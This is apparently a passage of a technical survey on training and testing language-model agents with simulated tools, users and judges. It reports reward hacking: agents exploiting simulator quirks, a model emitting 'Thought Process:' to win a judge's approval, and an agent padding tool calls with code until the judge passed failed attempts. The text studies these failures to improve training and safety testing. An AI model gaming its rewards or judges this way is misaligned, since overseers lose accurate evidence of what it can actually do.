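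Wrong rejections harmed learning much less than wrong approvals. In an extreme test, the scorer rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers, and both kept improving at arithmetic. A simulated shop that rejects valid calls may similarly teach an agent an unnecessary workaround, while one that accepts invalid calls removes the reason to learn valid ones. This is a concern for simulated training because several of the simulators described earlier tended to accept too much.

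Switching to a correct scorer for every tenth training step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one for every second step.

All of these errors were in the scoring of arithmetic, not in a simulated tool. They are most comparable to errors in systems like Simia-RL, where the simulator also determines the reward. Where a real database determines the reward, a wrong response from the simulator can mislead the agent but can't by itself turn a failure into a success. Many of a simulator's repeated errors are harmless. If a simulated shop always lists a three-day delivery time, and no decision depends on the date, the error affects every method equally.

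### How far apart can the two success rates be?

For a task with a single final reward between 0 and 1, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let ε be the simulator's largest error at any step, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of possible next responses, in any situation and after any action. If a task takes H steps, an agent's success rates in simulation and reality differ by at most

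Hε

This follows from comparing runs of the same agent in both worlds, with the random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step, the two worlds give different responses with probability at most ε, so the chance that they differ at least once in H steps is at most Hε. If they never differ, the runs are identical and earn the same reward; otherwise, the rewards differ by at most 1.

With ε = 0.02 and H = 20, the limit is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time in simulation could succeed anywhere between 20% and 100% of the time in reality. When two methods are compared, each one's simulated success rate could be off by that much, so the simulator is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their real success rates differ by more than 80 percentage points.

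The idea goes back to the "simulation lemma", which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. They showed that before an agent can plan with a model of its environment, every reward and transition probability in the model must be accurate to within a margin that shrinks with the square of both the number of steps and the number of possible states. A model can meet that requirement for a small grid of squares, but not realistically for a shop described in free text, which has a practically unlimited number of states. The Hε version doesn't depend on the number of states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for predicting how well a machine-learning program will perform without running the program, and adds a term for errors in judging the final result. If the judge's score can be off by 0.05, the limit in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.45.

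The limit is also a little loose, because two runs can diverge only once. The chance that they ever diverge is at most 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. The standard version for rewards that count less the later they arrive has a similar problem. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that it adds more misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. This helps explain why DreamGym's guarantee was too weak to be useful.

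### Why training finds the largest errors

The limit depends on the simulator's worst error, which nobody normally measures. Simulator tests report average accuracy over the situations they include, usually ones that competent agents reached. A simulator can be right 98% of the time on such a test and still always be wrong about an unchecked refund, because competent agents never try one. A single wrong step could cause the whole 70-point gap in the refund example, even if the rest of the simulation were perfect.

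A low average error can also provide a guarantee, but only for an agent that behaves like the one in the test. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma, which has two terms. The first is the model's error on the data it learned from, and the second grows with the difference between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that produced those data. Training is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so the second term tends to grow even if the first was small.

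A method's score in simulation is its real success rate plus the simulator's error, so an agent trained to maximise that score will favour methods that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten methods all succeed 50% of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a fixed amount, typically about ten points up or down. The method with the highest simulated score will be overrated by about 15 points on average. With a hundred such methods, it will be overrated by about 25. Underrated methods don't balance this out, because the agent abandons them.

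An agent must encounter a simulator error before training can reinforce behavior that exploits it, as the experiments with trigger words showed. A weak or briefly trained agent may never find the worst flaw in its simulator. Longer training and more varied attempts, which are usually desirable, make finding it more likely.

### The monsters that stopped firing

In the best-known case, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room in a scenario from the video game *Doom*. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

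The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The agent being trained, which had only 1,088 parameters, then learned entirely inside the second network's simulation instead of the actual game.

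In early experiments, the agent found movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator less predictable by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random each prediction is. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The ± values show how much the scores varied between games.

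| Temperature | Score in simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents were nearly perfect in simulation but no better than random movement in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agents scored higher in the real game than in simulation, because the simulation had become harder than the game. At 1.30, their score in the real game fell, apparently because the simulation had become too hard to learn from.

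At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fire no matter what the agent does, so it scores well without learning anything. The table is often read as showing exploitation at this setting, but it isn't really that, because the agent's movements don't cause the error as they do in the fireball trick. Higher temperatures probably helped with both problems, but you can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

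The agent could also read the simulator's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory. Most language-model agents lack this advantage. An agent that sees only a simulated tool's text has to discover errors from the responses and rewards. Choosing the temperature also requires some access to the real environment, because the agent with the highest simulated score in the table performed worst there.

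### A customer who is too predictable

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with language models. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter customer-service agent. Its tools acted on a real database, and the reward depended on the database's state, so only the customer was simulated. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0.

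The agent with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards in training and improved faster. The team then tested both agents on τ²-bench with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On the retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score stayed stable or kept rising, and eventually overtook the first's. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, as it had in training, the first agent's score didn't show this fall.

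A developer who tested only against the training simulator would therefore have missed the problem. Some published work tests agents only this way. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for planning long sequences of tool calls, uses tool responses written by a language model for both training and evaluation, so one can't tell from its scores whether an agent has adapted to patterns in that model's responses.

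Zeng and colleagues call the effect "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that the simulated customer gave away extra hints. This is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. The agent may instead have become used to one customer's way of writing and worse at understanding others. The experiment measured the loss with a second simulated customer, GPT-4.1, rather than with people. GPT-4.1 has its own habits, so the loss with real customers could be smaller or larger.

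Randomness may have helped in both experiments because it makes an error unreliable. In the refund example, suppose the simulator forgets to check a refund only half the time. The shortcut then succeeds in 55% of simulated attempts, compared with 60% for the sound method, so the agent learns the sound method. The shortcut would do better only if the simulator forgot more than 57% of the time. In the arithmetic experiments, too, the model didn't learn to exploit a false approval when it occurred in only half of the possible cases.

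Raising the sampling temperature can't fix an error that the simulator makes with high probability. If a simulated customer gives the order number in the first message 99% of the time, more randomness will vary the wording of that message but will rarely make the customer leave the number out.

### Too little practice with refusals

Zeng and colleagues argue that most artificial training data contain too few refusals and errors. Many methods start with a sequence of successful tool calls, and a customer's request is then written to match it. An agent trained on such data rarely sees a payment fail or a rule block a request, so it has little chance to learn how to recover.

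Their own system builds the shop's rules into the database, which rejects any change that breaks them, and starts tasks in situations where a rule is about to apply. The success rate of their 32-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. This gain reflects the whole system, including the training method, so it doesn't show how much the database's rejections contributed.

There is more direct evidence of harm from missing practice with requests that an agent can't fulfil. Shim and colleagues found that their agent did much better with simulated customers who asked for unavailable services when its training had included such customers.

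*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measured a related problem. As a seven-billion-parameter model learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, its reward rose steadily, but it also became more likely to invent tool use in tests where it had no tools or only irrelevant ones. This is probably because training rewarded using tools and seldom rewarded doing without them, which could happen as easily with real tools as with simulated ones. The problem is not inevitable, since the agents trained with Simia got better at recognising when not to call a tool.

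### Too little practice in asking

Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once, so an agent trained with them may not learn to ask for what is missing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All* by randomly replacing a share of the sentences in a cooperative simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible". The simulator got no indication that anything had been lost.

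The table shows the success rates of a four-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, all sentences | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, all sentences | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| All sentences | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
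| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

When 40% of the sentences were missing, the agent trained with the ideal customer lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench, less than the 14.7 points the untrained model lost. Training with the ideal customer improved the agent's results with the incomplete one from 32.0% to 41.2%. Training with incomplete customers did no better; its best result on ToolWOZ was 2.5 points higher, but repeated runs of the same training differed by up to 6.1 points.

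Telling the agent to ask more didn't help either. On ToolWOZ, a prompt that warned of incomplete replies made the agent ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success barely changed. The team then replayed 150 conversations from a point where an important detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat the reply at that point recovered about 41% of this gain, or 25% in the cases that survived a later check. Asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12% of the gain. The agent apparently struggled mainly to tell which missing details mattered.

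GRPO isn't well suited to teaching this, because it gives every message in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep private notes on what the task required, what was still missing and what it had tried. They then compared messages from different attempts when the notes described the same situation. With 40% of sentences missing, their agent reached 81.5% on ToolWOZ, compared with 74.8% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. On τ²-bench the difference was only 3.5 points. The method also helped somewhat with ideal customers, so it seems to be a better way of assigning credit in general.

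This distortion has been measured, but the results are mixed. Lyu and colleagues got their largest gains only when the simulated user withheld facts until the agent asked. Such a user may be easier to learn from than a customer who believes the agent has already heard everything. The word "inaudible" also warns the agent that something is missing, a warning real customers don't give when they leave out a detail.

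A developer may not notice from the reward that a simulated customer reveals information too early. *UserProxyBench* (2026) counted 480 cases of this failure, more than of any other kind. The agent's success rate differed by only about 4 points between conversations with and without it. The success rate was about 52 points lower when the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal, which happened in 134 cases.

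### Invented facts

An agent could also learn false information that its simulator made up. This concern is based more on how training works than on experiments. Like Simia, Zeng and colleagues' system doesn't train the agent to reproduce the tools' responses, so it doesn't directly teach the agent invented details such as a street address.

But the agent also repeats facts from the simulator in its own messages, and training does reinforce those messages. Suppose every simulated shop refunds cards within three days. An agent that promises three days without looking it up will always be right in simulation and will save a step. It may then make the same promise for a real shop that takes seven days. The risk is smaller if the facts change from task to task, as they do in fictional worlds, because then the agent has to look them up.

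EnvACE is more exposed, because its training also reinforces the tool responses that the agent invents.

### Rewards for changes that never happened

A simulator can report a cancellation that it never recorded. Some models in *EnvSimBench* made this kind of error, writing the right reply but getting the state wrong. A judge may reward the agent's attempt anyway, and Zeng and colleagues warn that agents may then learn to hold convincing conversations without getting anything done. They prevent this in their own system by checking the database, but don't test how often it happens without that check.

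Experiments have confirmed parts of this argument. Judges reward some failed attempts, as TRUSTEE's judge did, and agents learn to provoke such mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned that its judge accepted answers that only began as if to reason, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

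The same thing has happened with an agent that used tools. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes a training run that used the benchmark's scoring system as the reward. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model that judged part of the result to pass failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this. In these cases the error came from the judge and not from a simulated tool, but an agent rewarded for a cancellation that never happened can't tell which of the two was wrong.

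## Which design choices make simulated training work better?

A simulator's prompt can determine whether training with it helps an agent. In one experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent with 35 billion parameters practised with software tools imitated by a 397-billion-parameter simulator. Afterwards, it did slightly worse on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 software applications. The team then repeated the training with the same simulator but more detailed prompts, and the agent improved. The table also shows the results on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks with files, databases and online services.

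| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulated, without the detailed instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulated, with the detailed instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The Tool Decathlon scores are consistent with a benchmark of 108 tasks, so the drop is one task and the gain is four. The MCPMark result is more convincing. Its scores for the separate services correspond to about 29 completed tasks before training, 33 after ordinary simulated training and 43 after the controlled version. These counts imply averages of 22.8%, 26.0% and 33.9%, slightly different from the reported ones. Nearly all the additional completed tasks involve files, the Postgres database or the note-taking app Notion. The GitHub score didn't change.

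### What the instructions contained

The Qwen team based its simulator prompts on tasks that strong agents, such as Claude Opus 4.6, had completed with real tools, and kept only the attempts that passed an automated check. Each prompt had three parts: the tools and server settings, a summary of the hidden state, and instructions for how the simulator should behave at each turn.

For the shop's cancellation task, the summary might record that the order is pending and the shopper paid by gift card. The instructions might require the simulator to time out on the first cancellation call and to split a long list of orders over two pages. They would also specify what the shop's records must contain at the end for the attempt to succeed.

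The team concludes that missing state is the bottleneck, because a simulator without the facts gives responses too noisy to learn from. This is plausible, but the detailed prompts also made the tasks harder by adding errors and withholding results. No run gave the simulator the hidden state without also making the tasks harder, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes helped.

Tang and colleagues provide some separate evidence that giving the simulating model more information helps. Their agent scored 46.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks when that model had the user's goal, the user's personality and the expected tool calls. The score fell to 43.0% without the goal, 43.1% without the personality and 44.4% without the expected calls. But the same model also played the customer and the judge, so the drop may have come from worse judging rather than worse tool responses.

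Knowing the starting state doesn't guarantee correct updates either, as the results of *EnvSimBench* showed.

If the simulator's prompt describes the successful outcome, its responses could also leak the solution to the agent. The Qwen team rules this out as an explanation for the gains because both tests used real tools and tasks that did not appear in training. An agent that had only learned to pick up hints from the simulator would have found none in those tests. The agent therefore learned something useful, but the simulator may still have given hints during training. Any hints would have made the practice easier and probably less valuable, so the gains might have been larger without them.

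The method also requires access to the real environment, because another agent must first complete tasks there. It suits a company that can run its tools a few thousand times but not the millions of times that reinforcement learning may need.

### Searching an invented world

A search agent that already knows an answer can earn its reward without searching. A simulated search engine may also surround a true answer with false statements about real people and places. The Qwen team tried to avoid both problems by training search agents in fictional worlds, where the questions are about things that don't exist.

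The team built 1,000 of these worlds. For each, they collected real documents about a subject, designed a database with a similar structure and had a language model fill in 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. Database queries then produced the answers, and a model wrote questions to match them. One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but model numbers that don't exist. The team also ran automated searches to check that the invented facts couldn't be found online.

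During training, the simulator writes search results and web pages that agree with the world's initial description. It can invent further details, but the correct answer comes from the database, so a mistake by the simulator can't change it. The worlds use real brand names, so an agent could in principle still form a false belief about a real company.

The team tested the agents on WideSearch, whose 200 tasks require filling in a table with information from the real web. The item score measures the accuracy of individual cells, and the row score measures whether whole rows are right. Both are F1 scores out of 100.

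| Agent | Item score, before and after | Row score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.0 to 50.3 | 13.7 to 24.2 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.1 to 74.0 | 45.7 to 51.7 |

The larger agent improved less, but its gain is hard to explain as learning from a bigger model, because its simulator was no larger than the agent. For both agents, it is unclear how much the fiction contributed, because the team didn't train an agent on simulated searches about the real world for comparison, and the simulator was also following instructions that made the searches harder.

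### Beating a live search engine

The Qwen team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in fictional worlds reached an item score of 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for the agent trained on live search.

The agents also developed different habits. Both went from about five searches per task to 3.5. But the agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5.

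This difference comes from the simulator's instructions, which require search snippets, the short extracts under each result, to "tease information without fully answering". An agent in a fictional world therefore has to open pages to find the answer. Live snippets often give enough information to answer, so the agent trained on live search learned to skip the pages.

The agent trained in simulation made about 7.5 calls per task, counting searches and page visits, while the other agent made about five. The first agent's habit of opening pages probably helps on WideSearch, because a snippet rarely contains a whole row of a table. It learned this habit from simulated snippets that the team had deliberately made incomplete. Opening four pages would mostly waste time and money on a question such as the height of a mountain.

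The comparison doesn't show that simulated search is better in general. The two agents practised on different questions, and the one trained on live search might have caught up after step 60. A better test would be to train an agent on live search with shortened snippets. If that agent also scored about 50, the benefit would come from making agents read pages, which doesn't require a simulator. It would also help to count how many pages each agent opens when the snippet already has the answer.

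*LiteResearcher* (2026) falls between the two. It builds a virtual web with local search and browsing tools, isolated from the live internet so that outages and changing pages don't disrupt training.

### Environments that a model writes once

For tools that change records, the main alternative is to have a language model write the environment as code. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) built 191 environments this way in *EnvScaler*. A model reads existing tasks, infers what kind of system each one requires, and plans that system's data, rules and tools. It then writes the system as a Python program.

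Two other models test the result. One makes 100 calls, some deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, the response and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. The team discarded environments that passed fewer than 85% of these checks.

For each task, a model also writes a set of K small programs that inspect the final state. The reward is the share that pass:

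r = (number of checks passed) / K

In the shop, the programs might check that the order is cancelled, that the refund is $536.65 and that the money went to the gift card. An agent that refunds a credit card instead would score 2/3. The programs check only what their author thought of, so an agent that also cancelled somebody else's order could still get full marks.

*AutoForge* avoids this by comparing the whole database with a correct final version. The reward is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. This catches the extra cancellation, but it might also reject a harmless difference, such as a note worded differently.

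*AutoForge* starts from descriptions of the tools and links each tool to others that can use its output. Random walks through these links give sequences of calls, which a model combines into harder tasks. The system then runs the calls on the starting database and saves the resulting database as the correct version. Its ten environments contain 1,078 tasks.

Both approaches improved agents in tests with other executable environments. With Song and colleagues' environments, Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 28.9% to 37.0% after it imitated a stronger model, and then to 41.9% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone, with no stronger model to imitate, raised the score from 28.9% to 37.6%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained only 2.4 points from reinforcement learning alone.

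Training with *AutoForge* raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 58.8% to 74.8% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and from 26.3% to 76.3% on its telecom tasks. GPT-4.1 played the customer in both training and testing, so the agent may have adapted to GPT-4.1 in particular. When GPT-5 played the customer in testing, the agent scored higher, with 76.3% on retail and 90.4% on telecom. This suggests that the gains don't depend on GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 may also be an easier customer, and the paper gives no score for the untrained agent with GPT-5 as the customer.

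*AutoForge* also leaves attempts out of training when a judge finds that the simulated customer made a mistake. Without this step, the agent's training reward began to fall late in the run, apparently because training penalized correct actions.

### What the code leaves out

The price of writing environments is no longer much of an obstacle. Song and colleagues spent about $1.02 per environment, three quarters of it on testing, plus six cents per task scenario. At those rates, all 191 environments and roughly 7,000 scenarios would cost about $640, not counting the environments they discarded. Wang, Xu and colleagues spent about 57 cents on each of their 1,000 environments.

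Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation. Song and colleagues' environments don't include open web search, network delays or the ways real systems fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues' environments leave out logins, browsing and requests that an agent should refuse. After training in them, Qwen3-8B's score for recognising when no tool was suitable fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. The team attributes this drop to a reward rule that favoured using tools.

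Newer systems are closing some of these gaps. According to the survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, one system now generates working websites together with tasks and scoring programs. Tang and colleagues also object that generated environments stay fixed while the agent improves, so the tasks can become too easy. *Agent-World* (2026) addresses this by looking for weaknesses in the trained agent and generating new tasks that target them.

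Training also needs a wide enough variety of environments. When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained an agent in only ten of their environments, it became much worse. With 100 environments it clearly improved, and with 526 it improved further. *AutoForge* succeeded with only ten environments, but each had over 100 tasks, compared with at most ten in the other study. The number of tasks may therefore matter as much as the number of environments.

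Training environments don't have to resemble the final test closely. Song and colleagues trained one agent on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half. The agents scored 32.0% and 32.5%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained model.

### Code against simulation

Wang, Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between code and a language model for simulating tools. They trained agents on the same tasks with the same tools, but had either their code or GPT-5 produce the tools' responses. They tested models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on BFCL, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. The agents trained with the code's responses did better in all nine comparisons.

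Code may not be the whole reason, because the team's judge normally also checks how the database changed. A simulated environment has no database, so its judge presumably evaluated only the attempt. In a separate experiment, the team kept the code environments but changed how it determined the reward. The table combines both experiments and averages scores over the three model sizes.

| Tool responses in training | Source of the reward | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
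|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 simulator | Presumably a judge alone | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code | A judge alone | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code | A program alone | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code | A judge with the database comparison | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

Agents trained on real code did about as well as those trained with the simulator when the judge could not see what had happened in the database. Most of real code's advantage appeared only when the judge had that information. If this pattern holds elsewhere, executable environments help mainly by giving the judge reliable evidence, and consistent tool responses matter less than advocates of these environments suggest.

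A program alone didn't work well either. The team explains that its environments are imperfect, so a strict program sometimes fails an agent because of an error in the environment. The judge can recognise a crash and treat it as an environment error. Using the judge cost about $1.80 per training step, or roughly $170 for a full run. When a similar judge, GPT-5.1, scored the same attempts repeatedly, pairs of its verdicts agreed 95.5% of the time, which shows that it is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct.

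Tang and colleagues ran a comparison that came out in favour of TRUSTEE, their fully simulated system. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | BFCL, multi-turn | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
| Environments of Wang, Xu and colleagues | 39.8% | 30.0% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| *EnvScaler* | 44.5% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 8.8% |
| TRUSTEE | 46.4% | 26.0% | 45.6% | 17.5% |

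With a four-billion-parameter model, *EnvScaler* did better than TRUSTEE on everything in this table except telecom. Training the larger agent took 170 hours with *EnvScaler* and 30 with TRUSTEE, a difference Tang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of *EnvScaler*'s environments. Slow code is unlikely to be the reason, because in *AutoForge* running the environment took only about a seventh of the time and language models took the rest.

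Each team's method did best in its own comparison, and the results disagree partly because the teams ran their tests differently. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 87.8% on one category of single-turn BFCL tasks in Tang and colleagues' test, but 59.6% in the test by Wang, Xu and colleagues, where training raised the score to 80.4%. In the second test, agents had to reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them, so some of the gain may come from learning to use those commands.

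TRUSTEE also adjusts task difficulty as the agent improves, whereas the GPT-5 simulator used a fixed set of tasks. These systems therefore differ in more than their use of code or simulation, so neither comparison shows whether code or simulation is better.

### Checking the reward outside the simulator

The reward experiment suggests that developers who still want a simulator could compromise by letting it write the responses but not decide whether the agent succeeded. The fictional worlds work this way, since a database query fixes each answer before training starts. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) likewise combines a simulator with fixed checks of the state. It argues that environments written entirely by models are fragile, because a mistake in one part carries over into the next.

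A program outside the simulator can check whether an agent succeeded only if the agent's changes are stored somewhere. If the simulator only reports a cancellation in text, there is no database for the program to check. If a model updates the database, its errors can still affect the reward. The safest arrangement is for ordinary code to carry out the actions that determine success and for the simulator to handle everything else.

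*SWE-World* (2026) divides a programming environment in a similar way. Ordinary code handles reading, searching and editing real files, so the agent's edits can't disappear. A language model predicts only what would happen if the agent ran a program, which avoids having to set up the right software for every project. However, the reward is still simulated, because it is determined by a second model's predictions of the final test results.

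### Where to spend real experience

Most developers can get some real interactions, even if they can't get enough for all of training. Developers can use these interactions to build the simulator, mix them with simulated ones during training, or save them for the end of training.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 40,000 attempts at tasks in the household game ALFWorld, including failures, and used them to train a seven-billion-parameter model to simulate the game by predicting its responses. The model predicted 99.9% of the responses exactly. The best general-purpose model they tried, with three examples in its prompt, predicted 77.0%.

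Seven agents then played in the simulator, and their actions were replayed in the real game. The replayed attempts succeeded 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% when the agents played the real game directly. In the Trace2Env test, by contrast, almost nothing from the plainly prompted simulator worked on replay.

The method worked less well for the mock shop WebShop, even with 70,000 recordings. Replayed attempts succeeded 20.1% of the time, compared with 30.2% for direct play. The researchers attribute this to the variety of search results. Recording on this scale also takes many real steps. Even at ten steps each, 40,000 attempts make 400,000 steps, five times the 80,000 real steps that DreamGym's comparison agents trained on. Such a simulator is worth building only if developers reuse it for many agents or already have the recordings.

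*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a web agent on simulated pages and randomly mixes in successful attempts that experts made on real sites. The paper reports consistent gains on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on live websites.

Adding a real successful attempt to the simulated ones likely lets the agent learn from tasks it always fails. If eight simulated attempts all earn a reward of 0, the GRPO formula gives each a score of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Adding one real success with a reward of 1 gives that attempt a score of about +2.8 and each failure about −0.35, so the model learns from the demonstration. The real attempt also contains actions that worked on an actual website, which simulator errors can't affect. But if experts demonstrate only the usual approach, the agent may still learn a shortcut that works only in the simulator.

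Training in the real environment after the simulated one can correct errors the agent learned from the simulator. DreamGym's best results on two of its tests came from simulated training followed by 5,000 real steps. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order for a research agent, whose developers try out training methods in a local copy of the environment, then do the final training in the real one.

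No study here compares all three uses with the same number of real interactions for each. The evidence is most direct for finishing with real training, because DreamGym's comparison included agents trained only in simulation.

### Choosing an environment

A developer can usually decide by asking whether the rules can be written down and what the agent's actions change.

| What the agent will do | Reasonable starting point |
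|---|---|
| Change records under known rules, as in a shop or calendar | Code, with a reward based on the final database and a judge to catch environment errors |
| Search or read open-ended material | A simulator or a local copy of the web, with answers fixed in advance |
| Use software that is mostly predictable but partly hard to run | Code for the state, and a simulator for the remaining responses |
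| Serve customers | Code for the tools, and several different user simulators |
| Cope with rare failures | A simulator with specific instructions, or faults added to the code |

Code is the better default for the first kind of task because it costs about a dollar to try. If a generated environment keeps failing its tests, the developer finds out before spending anything on training.

Before training, a developer should send the real system a few dozen calls and compare its responses with the simulator's. Successful lookups reveal little, so the calls should include invalid ones that a simulator may wrongly accept, such as a second refund for the same order, a request missing a required field or a command that doesn't exist. A test account is enough for most of this, and if the service doesn't offer one, read-only calls will do.

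The developer should also check whether the reward matches the records for some finished attempts, both good and bad, and look most closely for false approvals.

During training, developers should regularly test the agent on a small set of tasks in the real system or a faithful copy. If the agent's score rises in simulation but falls on these tasks, that is a reason to stop training, even if the simulator looked accurate at the start. Developers should also count the agent's calls, because a habit such as opening four pages for every question may raise the cost of running the agent without lowering its score.

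## What can a test in a simulated environment show?

A test in a simulated environment can show that an agent is capable of a mistake, because one believable situation is enough to expose it. It is much worse at showing how often the agent will make that mistake in real use, or that the agent is safe. A pass is evidence of safety only if the simulated tools could have exposed a fault and the agent would have acted the same way with real tools.

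### Simulated tools in software testing

Programmers have long used stand-ins for databases and payment services when testing software. Toolkits for building agents now offer stand-ins whose responses come from a language model. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes an experimental one in Google's Agent Development Kit. It intercepts each tool call and first looks for a response the developer has prepared, such as "Payment declined" or a success message after a five-second delay. If nothing matches, a language model can write the response. If the developer hasn't listed the tool at all, the real tool runs. This is convenient, but a developer who forgets to list the refund tool could send out real refunds during a test.

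Prepared responses are more dependable than those the language model writes. A developer can make a payment tool fail in 30% of calls and fix the random seed, so that the pattern of failures can repeat from run to run. The seed doesn't control what the language model writes when no prepared response applies.

To keep its responses consistent, the model first works out how the tools depend on each other. For example, looking up an order requires a number that creating an order produces. The model then tracks what the agent has created and returns a "not found" error for anything else. In the shop example, the order existed before the conversation began, so the developer needs to supply a copy of the shop's data. Otherwise, the model may report that the order doesn't exist.

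Another toolkit, described in Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, has a model write every tool response and checks its format. Related tools can share a state, which consists of a description of the starting situation and a record of earlier calls. The description stays in every prompt, but by default the record holds only the last 20 calls. If an agent cancels a pending order in its third call and looks it up in its twenty-fourth, the simulator's prompt includes the order's original pending status but not the cancellation. Developers should raise the limit for long tasks.

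Tests in a simulated environment are good at finding faults in the agent. They can catch an agent that calls the wrong tool, promises a refund after the payment failed, or charges a customer twice because the first attempt timed out. They can't find faults in the tools, because the language model imitates the tools without running their code. A refund tool that credits the wrong card would go unnoticed, as would a login that the real service rejects or a field that it recently renamed. When the simulator reports that a call succeeded, that is also weak evidence that the real call would work, because simulators often accept calls that a real system would refuse.

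### Looking for dangerous mistakes

Some mistakes, such as emptying a bank account, are too dangerous to test for with real tools. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, the first large use of simulated tools in safety testing. GPT-4 wrote the tools' responses, working from descriptions of the tools. In the ordinary mode, it imitated the tools as faithfully as it could. In a second mode, it steered the responses towards situations in which a careless agent would do harm. For example, it might invent two customers of a shop with the same name. Another language model then judged whether the agent had acted safely.

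The test set had 36 toolkits and 144 cases. People reviewed the failures that the system found and judged that 68.8% of them could really occur. By the judge's count, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. The system was designed to find failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary use, and those agents are now long out of date. The test did show that a simulator could find plausible failures with little effort, provided that someone checked them.

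### A model that plays everyone else

Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates the whole situation rather than only the tools. A researcher describes a scenario in a paragraph. An "auditor" model then writes the agent's instructions, plays the user, and simulates the tools. If the agent refuses to do something, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model scores the resulting conversation.

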